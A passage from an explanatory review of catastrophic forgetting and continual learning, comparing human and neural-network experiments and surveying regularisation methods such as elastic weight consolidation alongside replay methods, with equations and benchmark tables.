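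Flesch and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a convolutional network, a standard design for image recognition, on the same kinds of trees and gardens. In random order, the network quickly learned both rules almost perfectly. In blocks, it learned the first rule, then the second, and its accuracy on the first fell back to chance. This is what one would expect if the second rule had replaced the first, because leafiness and branchiness varied independently, so using the second garden's rule in the first garden would give the right answer about half the time.

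The researchers then gave the classifier some prior knowledge of trees. They trained a separate network, without labels or rewards, to compress each tree picture into two numbers and rebuild the picture from them. The two numbers came to represent leafiness and branchiness. The compressing part of this network became the fixed first stage of the classifier, which then retained some of the first rule after learning the second but still forgot a good deal of it.

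Prior knowledge seems to matter for people too. In another experiment, participants arranged tree pictures by similarity before training. Those whose arrangements already separated leafiness from branchiness did better after blocked training than the others. The difference was not significant after random-order training.

People may still have forgotten some of what they learned, because the main measure was accuracy on the mixed test, not the loss since the end of the first block. Someone could forget part of the first rule and still do better than a person who never properly learned either rule. Flesch and colleagues also included only people who scored above 55 per cent on the test, which left 583 of 768 recruits across all their experiments. But someone who had mastered the second rule and completely forgotten the first would still have been included, with a score of about 75 per cent.

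Blocked practice is not always better for people. When each rule depended on a combination of leafiness and branchiness, which is hard to put into words, people reached about the same accuracy on all four schedules. The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* cites evidence that varied practice helps people learn sports, foreign languages, abstract mathematics and the styles of famous painters. The more reliable result is that blocked training erased the network's first rule but did people no comparable harm.

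### Teaching a network to use the task cue

The network's input included the garden, so it could have kept a separate rule for each garden. Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, investigated why it didn't. They replaced the trees with blobs of light whose horizontal position mattered in one task and vertical position in the other. Two extra inputs indicated the current task.

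During a long block, the task signal never changes, so the network can learn the rule without using it. When the next block begins, training changes the rule for every input, so the network applies the second rule in both tasks. Random-order training requires the network to use the signal, because the same blob can need different answers. The signal then switches hidden units on or off depending on the task. About 20 per cent of the hidden units became specific to one task after random-order training, compared with none after blocked training.

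Flesch and colleagues made two changes to the network. First, they followed each ordinary training step with a Hebbian step, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. This links each task signal to the hidden units that carry information relevant to that task. The two signals come to select different units, so learning the second task no longer overwrites the first.

The other change made the task signals "sluggish", so each trial's signal still contained some of the signal from earlier trials. This does no harm in a long block, because the earlier trials had the same signal. When the tasks come in random order, the signal for one task is often mixed with the signal for the other, and the network drifts towards a single compromise rule.

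With both changes, the network matched the performance of the people in the 2018 experiment, including their lower accuracy after random-order training. Flesch and colleagues built the model to explain those data, so the match is only modest evidence that brains work this way. But the result shows that a small network can learn two conflicting tasks in sequence without storing old examples, if it gets a clear signal of which task it is doing.

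### Similar rules help at first and interfere later

The two gardens always had unrelated rules. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) varied how similar the rules were between tasks. Participants learned where six fictional plants grew on a circular planet. They turned a dial to a plant's summer location, saw the right answer, and then did the same for winter. Each task's rule was a fixed angle from the summer location to the winter one, for example 120 degrees clockwise.

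After 120 trials of task A, six new plants appeared without announcement, and participants did 120 trials of task B. The rule stayed the same in the Same group, changed by 30 degrees in the Near group and by 180 degrees in the Far group. Then the original plants came back. Participants still got feedback on summer locations but not on winter ones, so their winter answers showed which rule they were now using.

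Each group had about 100 people, and each person had a twin network trained on the same plants in the same order. The networks had 12 inputs (one for each plant), 50 hidden units and four outputs for the coordinates of the summer and winter locations. They learned more slowly than people, so Holton and colleagues ran them through each phase 100 times.

Accuracy was 1 minus the error divided by 180 degrees, so guessing would score 0.5 on average. Transfer was the change in winter accuracy between the last round of old plants and the first round of new ones. Interference was the estimated probability that someone used rule B when tested again on task A.

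Similar rules led to more transfer and more interference in both people and networks. When the new plants appeared, accuracy fell by about 0.24 more in the Far group than in the Same group, and by about 0.18 more than in the Near group. When the old plants came back, people in the Near group were about 20 percentage points more likely than those in the Far group to use the new rule. Both results held in a second sample of participants.

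The networks showed the same pattern in a more extreme form. After task B, the Near networks used the new rule for all the old plants, while the Far networks returned to the old rule without any interference. When the new plants first appeared, the Far networks' accuracy fell almost to zero, as it would if they applied the old rule and answered on the opposite side of the planet. People's errors, by contrast, were widely scattered, which suggests that they dropped the old rule and started again.

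### How networks share or separate two tasks

Holton and colleagues traced the cause inside the networks. Each plant produces a pattern of activity in the 50 hidden units, which can be treated as a point in 50-dimensional space. After training on task A, the points for all six plants lie in one plane, and the same output weights convert each point into a summer and a winter location. These weights therefore store the rule for all the plants.

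When a new plant appears, feedback on its summer location moves its point to a suitable place in this plane. The shared output weights then give a winter location at the old angle. If the rule is the same, this answer is right the first time, which is transfer. If the rule has changed by 30 degrees, the answer is only 30 degrees off, for an accuracy of 0.83. Training corrects the error by adjusting these weights, but the old plants are still in this plane, so their winter answers also shift by 30 degrees, which is interference.

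A change of 180 degrees works differently, and the coordinates show why. Let $s$ be the two coordinates of a plant's summer location, at distance 1 from the centre, and let $R_\theta$ be a rotation by the angle $\theta$. If the old rule is $\theta$ and the new one is $\varphi$, the correct outputs for the two seasons are $(s, R_\theta s)$ under the old rule and $(s, R_\varphi s)$ under the new one. The cosine similarity between them is

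$$\frac{s \cdot s + R_\theta s \cdot R_\varphi s}{2} = \frac{1 + \cos(\varphi - \theta)}{2}$$

This value is 1 for the Same group, 0.93 for the Near group and 0 for the Far group. In the Far group, summer feedback pushes a new plant's point towards one place in the old plane, and winter feedback pushes it towards the opposite place. The two cancel out, so learning stalls for a while. The network then starts using a second plane at right angles to the first (an orthogonal representation), where it can learn the new rule without changing its answers for the old plants.

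The measurements fit this account. Holton and colleagues found an angle of 0 degrees between the planes for the two tasks in the Same and Near networks, and 90 degrees in the Far networks. Only the Far networks learned slowly at the start of task B. Whether human brains separate the tasks in the same way is unknown, because the experiment recorded only people's answers.

### Lumpers and splitters

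The Near group's average combined two sharply different patterns of behaviour. Of the 80 people in the analysis, 38 (47.5 per cent) used the new rule for the old plants and 42 went back to the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the first group lumpers and the second splitters. The analysis left out another 21 people who had kept using the old rule throughout task B, because a rule they had not learned could not interfere. Lumpers therefore made up 38 of the 101 people in the whole Near group.

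The researchers reproduced much of this split by changing the size of the networks' random starting weights. In the rich regime, the weights into the hidden units start small, so training determines where each plant's point goes, and the plants end up sharing a plane. In the lazy regime, those weights start large, so each plant already has its own random position before training, and the network mostly learns separate answers for individual plants. After task B, the planes for the two tasks were less than 1 degree apart in the rich networks and 75 degrees apart in the lazy ones.

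| Measure, Near group | Lumpers | Splitters | Rich networks | Lazy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the new rule for old plants (0 to 1) | High by definition | Low by definition | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Change in accuracy when new plants appear | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy on a plant that never had winter feedback | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer locations in task A | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

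Lumpers were better than splitters at applying the rule to new cases, both when task B began and with a task A plant whose winter location they had never seen. Greater attention doesn't explain this, because lumpers were worse at remembering summer locations, which had to be memorised one by one. They were also worse at recalling whether a plant had first appeared in the first or second half of the study (75.5 per cent correct, against 90.2 per cent for splitters).

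Splitters would look like the better learners on a standard forgetting score because they kept the old rule, but that score doesn't measure their weaker generalisation. The networks' averages don't closely match the human ones, and no known feature of the brain corresponds to the size of a network's starting weights. It is also unclear whether people would remain lumpers or splitters in another task.

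Holton and colleagues also tried three common remedies for forgetting: elastic weight consolidation (a form of regularisation), replay, and networks with separate modules. None reproduced the splitters' behaviour as well as lazy networks did. Splitters avoided interference but generalised poorly, as if they had memorised the answers. These simulations tested whether the remedies resemble people, not how well they work. A remedy that kept the old rule and also generalised well would not match the splitters, because it would generalise better than they did.

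The result doesn't rule out replay or similar processes in the brain either, because the whole session took about 35 minutes and, as Holton and colleagues point out, such processes may need more time. Later work has used the task to study networks alone. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) and *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (2026) train recurrent networks, which process inputs in sequence, on trials from the original experiment. Both papers say they do not use the task as a model of human behaviour.

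### Where the experiments disagree

Flesch and colleagues' network completely lost its first rule in the garden experiment, although the two rules were unrelated, while Holton and colleagues' Far networks kept theirs in the planet experiment. The difference in inputs probably explains much of this. In the garden experiment, the same kinds of trees appeared in both tasks, so only the garden showed which rule applied, and blocked training taught the network to ignore the garden. In the planet experiment, each plant had its own input, so the network could separate the tasks without any other cue. McCloskey and Cohen's word pairs resemble the garden tasks, since each syllable needed two different answers depending on the list.

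People also kept the garden rules apart fairly well, but nearly half of the Near group in the analysis overwrote the planet rule. The garden rules were unrelated and a picture showed which one to use, whereas the Near rules differed by only 30 degrees and nobody told participants that the rule had changed. Holton and colleagues' account predicts little interference in the gardens, so the two human results are compatible with each other. But no experiment has varied both the similarity of the rules and the presence of a cue, so it is hard to say which matters more.

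The Near group's average combined two subgroups that behaved very differently, and averages in the older human data may do the same. If people remember half of a list on average, each person may have forgotten half of it, or some may have forgotten nearly everything and others very little. Barnes and Underwood's curve therefore shows that forgetting was gradual on average, but not that each person forgot gradually.

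### Practice, time and the number of tasks

In both modern experiments, the networks practised much more than the people. Flesch and colleagues' network had 10,000 trials on each rule, compared with 200 for a person. Holton and colleagues' networks went through each phase 100 times, while people did so once. The networks needed the extra practice because they started from random weights, but it also made training on the second task much more likely to overwrite what they had learned from the first. These experiments are therefore better evidence about what causes forgetting than about how much more networks forget than people do.

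The experiments also tested people in a single session, soon after learning, so they don't measure retention over years, which Bahrick's study of school Spanish did. The networks were tiny by current standards, with 50 hidden units in the planet experiment. Holton and colleagues used linear networks, whose units only add up weighted inputs. They also found the main effects in a simple nonlinear network, but left deeper networks to future work.

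Both experiments had only two tasks, and the Far networks' way of avoiding interference may not extend to a third. The two seasons have four output coordinates, and two rules 180 degrees apart leave no room for a third rule whose answers are unrelated to both. By the formula above, any third rule's similarities to those two add up to 1, so it must resemble at least one of them. People may handle longer sequences by breaking tasks into reusable parts, but Holton and colleagues leave this for future experiments.

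## Regularisation: penalising changes to important weights

Regularisation methods protect earlier tasks by adding a penalty to the loss. Most keep no old examples, only a short summary of what the network learned, so they meet one of the stricter criteria for human-like retention. They retain earlier tasks almost completely when the network is told which task it faces. But when it must distinguish classes from different tasks, the best-known versions barely outperform plain sequential training.

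### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced the most widely used method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). The network first trains on task A as usual, and the experimenter saves the final value $a_i$ of each weight $\theta_i$.

The next step estimates how much each weight matters to A. For every training image $x$, the network gives a probability to each possible label $y$. The derivative of the logarithm of that probability shows how strongly the prediction reacts to a small change in one weight. Squaring the derivative and averaging over labels and images gives the weight's Fisher information:

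$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

The network then trains on task B, with this penalty added to B's ordinary loss $\mathcal{L}_B$:

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - a_i)^2$$

Each term of the sum pulls a weight back toward its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for weights with more Fisher information. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one.

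The Fisher information is a sensible measure of stiffness because, near a minimum, it equals the second derivative of the loss. It therefore shows how steeply A's loss rises when a weight moves away. The penalty approximates A's loss by a bowl around the old solution, so it can stand in for A's data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

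The first term on the right is B's loss with its sign reversed, and the last does not depend on the weights. The middle term contains everything that A's data contribute. EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on the saved weights, narrow for important weights and wide for the others.

The name refers to the consolidation of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow stronger, and the tiny spines that carry them stay enlarged for months while the mouse learns other things. If experimenters erase only those spines, the mouse forgets the skill. This is good evidence that brains protect some memories by making particular connections less changeable. The experiments don't show whether synapses track anything like the Fisher information.

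### What the penalty does to one weight, and to two

Suppose a network has a single weight $\theta$. Both losses are quadratic. Task A's is lowest at 0, and task B's is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, which has a curvature of 1 and is lowest at 1. If $s$ is the strength of the penalty ($\lambda$ times the Fisher information), training on B minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2 + \frac{s}{2}\theta^2$$

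Setting the derivative to zero gives $\theta = 1/(1+s)$. With no penalty ($s = 0$), the weight moves to 1 and the model forgets A. With $s = 9$, the weight stops at 0.1, which is almost perfect for A, but B's loss falls only from 0.5 to 0.405. With $s = 1$, the weight stops halfway, at 0.5, which suits neither task.

EWC can do better than this in a large network because many weights hardly affect performance on task A. It penalises changes to these weights only weakly, so they can change as task B requires. The method depends on the network having enough such weights and on identifying them correctly.

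Important weights are hard to identify because the effect of changing one can depend on the others. The earlier network, with output $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, has weights (1, 1) after task A, although (0, 2) would solve both A and B. Task A only requires the two weights to add up to 2, so lowering one does no harm if the other rises by the same amount. EWC rates each weight separately and penalises moving either away from 1. Training on B then lowers $w_1$ and leaves $w_2$ where it is, so the output for A falls. A penalty on changes in the sum would let training reach (0, 2). The full Fisher information matrix contains this information about how weights interact, but it has an entry for every pair of weights, which makes a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. EWC therefore keeps only the diagonal, which has one entry per weight.

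Penalties also add up as the number of tasks grows. If nine earlier tasks each hold the single weight at 0 with a strength of 1, their total strength is 9, and again the weight covers only a tenth of the distance. *Affect and Effect* (2026) describes this problem in networks that learn to recognise emotions from the brain recordings of one person after another. The penalties constrain the network so much that its weights can barely change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived the penalty for two tasks, and *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (McCaffary, 2021) notes that Ferenc Huszár has questioned its use for more than two.

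The same trade-off between retention and new learning appears in robot control. *RECALL* (2026) fine-tuned a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions, using new demonstrations of tasks the model had failed. Strong EWC penalties kept success on the other tasks near its original level but let the model learn little from the demonstrations, while weak penalties allowed more learning and more forgetting. Replay balanced learning and retention better than EWC did.

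### Synaptic intelligence and learning without forgetting

EWC measures importance once, after training on a task has ended. Synaptic intelligence, the method of Zenke and colleagues, measures it along the way. At each training step, a weight's change multiplied by the slope of the loss gives approximately that weight's share of the change in loss. Adding up these shares over the whole task gives the weight's total contribution, $\omega_i$, to the fall in the loss. Its importance is

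$$\Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{\Delta_i^2 + \xi}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the total distance the weight moved and $\xi$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty is the sum of $\Omega_i$ times the squared change in each weight, multiplied by an overall strength.

Suppose a single weight moves from 2 to 0 while the loss, $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$, falls from 2 to 0. The weight's contribution is 2 and the squared distance is 4, so its importance is 0.5 if $\xi$ is negligible. With an overall strength of 1, the penalty is $0.5\,\theta^2$, exactly the old loss. Real losses aren't quadratic, and training on small batches adds noise that usually makes the importance too high. But the method needs no separate pass through the data. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) points out that under plain gradient descent, a connection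 could estimate its contribution by summing its own squared changes. This makes the method somewhat more plausible for a brain.

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) penalises changes to the network's outputs instead of changes to its weights. The method first runs every image of the new task through the old network and records the probabilities it assigns to the old labels. In Split MNIST, for example, a network that knows only 0 and 1 might give a particular 3 a 70 per cent probability of being a 0. This probability doesn't help identify the 3, but it records how the old network behaves. The network then learns the new labels with a loss that also penalises departures from the recorded probabilities.

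This method needs none of the old images, but the new ones have to resemble them enough to show what the old network had learned. Li and Hoiem's network stayed accurate on old tasks and usually did better on the new task than a network trained with ordinary fine-tuning. Another group tried an almost identical method and concluded that they needed to keep the old data. Li and Hoiem think the results differed because the two groups chose different tasks. They started with a network trained on a very large image collection and added smaller tasks, while the other group started with a small task and added large ones.

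### Early results on scrambled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on Permuted MNIST, in which each task scrambles the pixels differently. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalising changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but left the network unable to learn the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned new tasks and retained the old ones, and its error rate grew only modestly as tasks were added. Synaptic intelligence did about as well, performing only slightly worse than joint training after ten such tasks. In 2025, Loke, Quadri and colleagues repeated the EWC experiment in a paper with the same title as the original. They confirmed that networks forget much less with EWC than with plain training, but learn new tasks slightly less well.

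In the Atari experiment, an agent played ten video games in turn and returned to each several times. Each game was scored from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better), so the maximum total was 10. The total stayed below 1 with plain gradient descent. EWC allowed the agent to learn several games, but it did not match using a separate network for each game. The EWC agent also replayed recent experiences from each game and had a few weights reserved for each, so the result does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

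Kirkpatrick and colleagues suspected that the importance estimates partly caused the shortfall. They added noise to the weights of an agent trained on a single game, changing them only in ways that, according to the Fisher information, should not have affected its score. The score fell, so EWC evidently leaves some needed weights free to change.

### The same methods in three settings

In both experiments, the network never had to tell apart classes it had learned at different times. Van de Ven and colleagues (2022) tested the methods on this task and in the two easier settings. The table shows the final accuracy in per cent for the three regularisation methods, with plain sequential training as the lower baseline and joint training as the target.

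| Test and method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Split MNIST** | | | |
| Plain sequential training | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 99.2 | 66.9 | 21.2 |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 |
| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| **Split CIFAR-100** | | | |
| Plain sequential training | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
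| EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

On Split CIFAR-100, EWC closes 86 per cent of the gap between plain and joint training when the network is given the task identity. It closes 11 per cent in the domain-incremental setting and about 1 per cent in the class-incremental one. All three settings use essentially the same network, photographs and method, apart from the output units and what the network must predict in the test.

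Learning without forgetting does much better on the photographs than on the digits, although the digits are the easier test. On the photographs, it closes about 40 per cent of the gap in both harder settings. In their 2024 chapter, van de Ven and colleagues write that the method tends to work well when the inputs of different tasks have a similar structure, as natural images do. That may explain the difference between its results on the two tests.

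On Split MNIST, van de Ven and colleagues also tried a method that penalises changes in the outputs for 100 stored examples of each digit. It reached 77.4 per cent in the class-incremental setting, so a penalty can work there if it uses stored examples. Replaying the same number of stored examples did better.

### Why a penalty does not teach new distinctions

In the class-incremental version of Split MNIST, the network has ten output units, one for each digit, and converts their values into probabilities that add up to 1. When the network trains on an image of a 2, the target is 1 for the digit 2 and 0 for the other nine, and each output value changes in proportion to the difference between its probability and its target. This raises the output for 2 and lowers the outputs for 0 and 1, and there are no more images of 0 or 1 to raise them again. In the task-incremental version, each pair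 of digits has its own output units, so training on one pair doesn't change the output units for the others.

A penalty on weight changes resists both the useful and the harmful parts of an update. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument precise. The update for each new image contains one component that teaches the new class and another that suppresses the old classes, and the second component differs from image to image. The penalty depends only on the current weights, so it applies the same push for every image and can at best cancel the average suppression.

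One experiment tested whether better importance estimates would help, using two digit pairs and a network small enough to calculate the full Fisher matrix. The full matrix protected the first pair better than EWC's diagonal approximation did. But the loss over all four digits still fell at first and then rose, as it did with EWC and with plain training. Interactions between weights therefore matter, but accounting for them would not be enough to make the method work in this setting.

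The network must also compare digits that it never saw together in training, such as 1 and 2, so even perfect protection of the important weights would not be enough. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that regularisation alone is poorly suited to this comparison. A penalty on weight changes gives the network no old examples or descriptions to compare with new ones.

EWC also performs poorly when the network starts with good visual features. De Haan and colleagues tested networks with a fixed, pretrained first stage on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Joint training reached 92.2 per cent accuracy, EWC 20.9 and plain training 19.6. A lack of prior knowledge of images therefore can't be the main reason EWC fails here.

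De Haan and colleagues' own method applies the protection earlier, while the network is processing each image, by penalising changes to the activity of units that were important for earlier tasks. It stores no old examples and reached 51.4 per cent on class-incremental Split MNIST, against 19.8 for EWC. Replay with 200 stored images reached 71.1. The new method needs many passes through the network for each step, and they say it doesn't yet scale well to larger networks.

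### Repairing the importance estimate

EWC has another flaw, which is easier to fix. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, show that the importance estimate almost vanishes for examples the network has learned well. Many programs compute the Fisher information from the correct label alone. For the last layer's weights, an example's contribution is then proportional to the squared difference between the predicted probability and the target. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, this is 0.001 squared, or one millionth. An example given a probability of 0.5 counts 250,000 times as much. Raising $\lambda$ increases every penalty by the same factor, so the imbalance remains.

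Averaging over all labels, as in the formula for $F_i$ above, reduces the imbalance, but the undecided example still counts about 250 times as much as the confident one. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (2026) warns that programs use several such versions under the name "Fisher", and that they are not interchangeable.

Liu and Chang's fix reverses the sign of the output values only while computing importance. The confident example now has a large difference between probability and target, so the method strongly protects the weights that produced its prediction. They tested this on class-incremental CIFAR-100 with no stored images. The second column of the table shows the score a network would get if it classified the last task perfectly and could classify nothing else.

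| Number of equal tasks | Last task only | EWC | Synaptic intelligence | Repaired EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.0 | 17.8 | 13.1 | 46.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 29.4 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 18.0 |

The original EWC scores about as well as a network that knows only its last task. The repaired version clearly retains more, so part of EWC's poor record came from a bad estimate rather than the idea of a penalty. This is consistent with De Haan and colleagues' argument, which rules out cancelling the interference image by image but not reducing it on average. However, the repaired version's accuracy falls from 46.9 to 18.0 per cent as the same 100 classes arrive in more and smaller portions, and a human-like learner should depend much less on how the classes are divided.

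Liu and Chang also took a model that already linked images and text and trained it on four tasks in sequence. They measured forgetting as a share of what the model had originally gained from training on each task, which, unlike the usual forgetting score, corrects for guessing. After the fourth task, the model had lost 72 per cent of its gain on the first task with EWC and 50 per cent with the repaired version. It learned the new tasks equally well with both.

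Penalties can also help as part of a larger method. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) starts from pretrained image models and trains only small added matrices, a common way to save computation. Adding EWC to this method raised accuracy by an average of 8.92 points across four image collections.

### When the network knows the task

Supporters of regularisation can reply that the class-incremental test is the wrong one for many uses. Van de Ven and colleagues give the examples of sports and musical instruments, where the learner normally knows which skill is needed. A system can also sometimes identify the task itself. Kirkpatrick and colleagues' agent worked out from the screen which Atari game it was playing, and telling it the game improved its scores only modestly. Avoiding stored data also has practical benefits, such as privacy. *In Defense of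 the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (2021) defends Li and Hoiem's method for task-incremental learning and stresses that it needs only the current task's data.

Some researchers now consider EWC best suited to the task-incremental setting. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) tests it only there because of its poor record in the other two settings. The paper estimates each weight's importance with little computation, using numbers that common training programs already keep. This estimate did slightly better than the usual one.

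The difficulty with this defence is that when the task is known, a network can avoid forgetting by much simpler means. On task-incremental Split CIFAR-100, van de Ven and colleagues divided the same number of weights among ten separate small networks and got 76.8 per cent. Of the three regularisation methods in the table, only learning without forgetting did better, at 78.6, while EWC and synaptic intelligence scored slightly less. Sharing weights is justified only if learning one task helps with another. Zenke and colleagues found some sign of this in a sequence of six image tasks, each with its own outputs. On every task but the first, the network with synaptic intelligence did at least as well as a new network trained on that task alone.

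## Replay: rehearsing stored or generated examples

Replay mixes examples from earlier tasks, either stored or generated, into the training on each new task, whereas a weight penalty uses no old examples. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, replay was the only approach among the best in all three settings. But most replay methods keep exact copies of old data, and much of their accuracy seems to come from those copies rather than from what the weights have retained.

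### Complementary learning systems

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) makes the best-known biological argument for replay, starting from amnesia. In the 1950s, surgeons removed large parts of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobes, from both sides of the brain of a patient known as HM. Afterwards he had great trouble remembering new events, and he had lost his memories of the weeks and months before the operation. His intellect and older memories seemed intact. In some severe cases of amnesia, the loss of past memories reaches back 15 years or more.

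Animal experiments show the same pattern over shorter times. Rats later performed at chance if experimenters damaged their hippocampal system within a day of an experience, but did much better if the experimenters waited longer. If memories only faded, a longer delay could never help, so something must have changed the memories in the meantime.

McClelland and colleagues explain this with two learning systems. The hippocampal system records an experience quickly and later reinstates it in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Each reinstatement changes the connections there a little. Once enough changes have built up, the neocortex can produce the memory on its own, so damage to the hippocampus no longer erases it.

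In this account, the neocortex has to learn slowly because of the interference that McCloskey and Cohen found in networks. A network discovers the structure that many items share only if it learns each item gradually, interleaved with the others. A separate fast store can take in a new experience at once and then replay it to the slow learner, mixed with other experiences.

The theory has had much support since, but *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus* notes that people also learn structure within minutes, apparently with the help of the hippocampus, so the division of labour is less clear than the theory first proposed. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* objects to the idea that the hippocampus transfers memories. A person can watch a film once and describe it in detail later, and the paper doubts that the hippocampus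 could capture all this and then pass the same record on. Replay algorithms rely only on the theory's claim about interleaving, which neither objection disputes.

### Filling a buffer, mixing batches, updating

Experience replay is the simplest version for networks. The program keeps a buffer, a limited store of old examples, and repeats three steps:

1. Fill the buffer. A common rule, reservoir sampling, gives every example so far the same chance of a place. If the buffer holds $k$ examples, the $n$th example enters with probability $k/n$ and replaces one at random. Other rules give each class or task an equal share.
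2. Mix a batch from new examples and examples in the buffer, for instance 64 new and 32 old.
3. Update the weights with one step of gradient descent on the combined loss.

Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, write this loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim B}\left[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right]$$

where $D$ is the new data, $B$ the buffer, $\ell$ the loss on one example and $f_\theta$ the network. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the old examples count.

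In the two-weight network used earlier, replaying task A's single stored example during training on B is enough to reach weights that solve both tasks. In class-incremental Split MNIST, replaying images of 0 and 1 raises the outputs for those digits, which training on 2 and 3 pushes down. Replay also puts digits from different pairs into the same batch, so the network can learn to tell them apart.

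The buffer's size limits how well replay works. Experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 500 training images per class, often cap the buffer at 2,000 images in total, so each class's share shrinks as new classes arrive.

| Classes so far | Stored images per class | Share of the class's training images |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 40% |
| 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 50 | 40 | 8% |
| 100 | 20 | 4% |

When the last ten classes arrive, the 90 old ones have about 22 images each and the new ones 500 each. If the program is equally likely to draw any image, the network trains on each new class more than 20 times as often as each old one, and it becomes biased towards the new classes. Some methods, such as BiC, correct for this bias.

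### Generated examples, and the 2022 results

Generative replay avoids storing old examples by training a generator alongside the classifier. The generator is a network that produces images resembling its training data. When a new task begins, the old generator produces images like those from earlier tasks, and the old classifier labels them. Both networks then train on the generated and new images together. The generator needs this rehearsal because it can also forget, but its flaws can build up as it trains on its own output.

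Brain-inspired replay, a later variant, generates the network's internal activity patterns instead of whole images. Van de Ven and colleagues compared both variants with experience replay and with A-GEM, which stores examples but uses them only to block updates that would raise the loss on old tasks. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Method | Stored images per class | Split MNIST, domain-incremental | Split MNIST, class-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, domain-incremental | Split CIFAR-100, class-incremental |
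|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Experience replay | 100 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| A-GEM | 100 | 87.7 | 65.1 | 20.5 | 20.4 |
| Generative replay, whole images | 0 | 95.6 | 90.4 | 20.5 | 9.7 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 0 | 97.3 | 94.4 | 30.3 | 25.8 |
| Joint training | All | 98.6 | 98.2 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

In the class-incremental setting, experience replay closes 88 per cent of the gap between plain and joint training on the digits and 71 per cent on the photographs. EWC closes about 1 per cent on each. Replay did worse on the photographs even though the 100 stored images per class were 20 per cent of the training data, compared with less than 2 per cent for the digits.

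Generating whole images works on digits but closes only 5 per cent of the class-incremental gap on photographs, which are much harder to generate. Generating internal activity closes 43 per cent of that gap. Both methods need a generator as well as a classifier, and the two together can have up to three times as many weights as the classifier alone. When the task is known, the four replay methods have much closer scores, all over 98 per cent on the digits and between 71 and 79 per cent on the photographs.

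A generator can also be more useful for classifying images than for replaying them. One method in the comparison learns a separate generative model of each class and assigns a test image to the class whose model fits it best. It reached 46.8 per cent on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100, close to joint training, without replay or stored images. Like brain-inspired replay, it models the network's internal features, but it compares the classes at test time rather than during training.

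### GDumb: a network trained only on the buffer

A replay score reflects both what the network's weights have retained and what the network relearns from the buffer. *GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) describes a method that removes the effect of retention. The program fills a buffer as the data arrive, deleting a random image from the largest class if the buffer is full and a new class appears. It waits until the test to train a network, starting from random weights and using only the buffer, so the network has no earlier training from which to retain anything.

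Prabhu and colleagues compared it with specialised methods, using tests that other researchers had designed for those methods. The two middle rows of the table show accuracy averaged over the stages of training, and the other rows show accuracy at the end of training.

| Test | Stored images | GDumb | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, class-incremental, one pass through the data | 500 | 91.9 | 87.6 |
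| Split CIFAR-10, class-incremental, one pass | 1,000 | 61.3 | 49.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks, many passes | 2,000 | 45.2 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 classes at first and then one at a time, many passes | 1,000 to 2,000 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| CIFAR-100, task-incremental, one pass | 1,105 | 60.3 | 68.5 |

GDumb's large wins came in tests that allow one pass through the data. The other methods could reuse an image only if it was in the buffer, while GDumb could train on its whole buffer repeatedly. On every dataset except MNIST, GDumb also trained on artificially combined images, which helps when data are scarce. Part of its lead may therefore come from a better training procedure.

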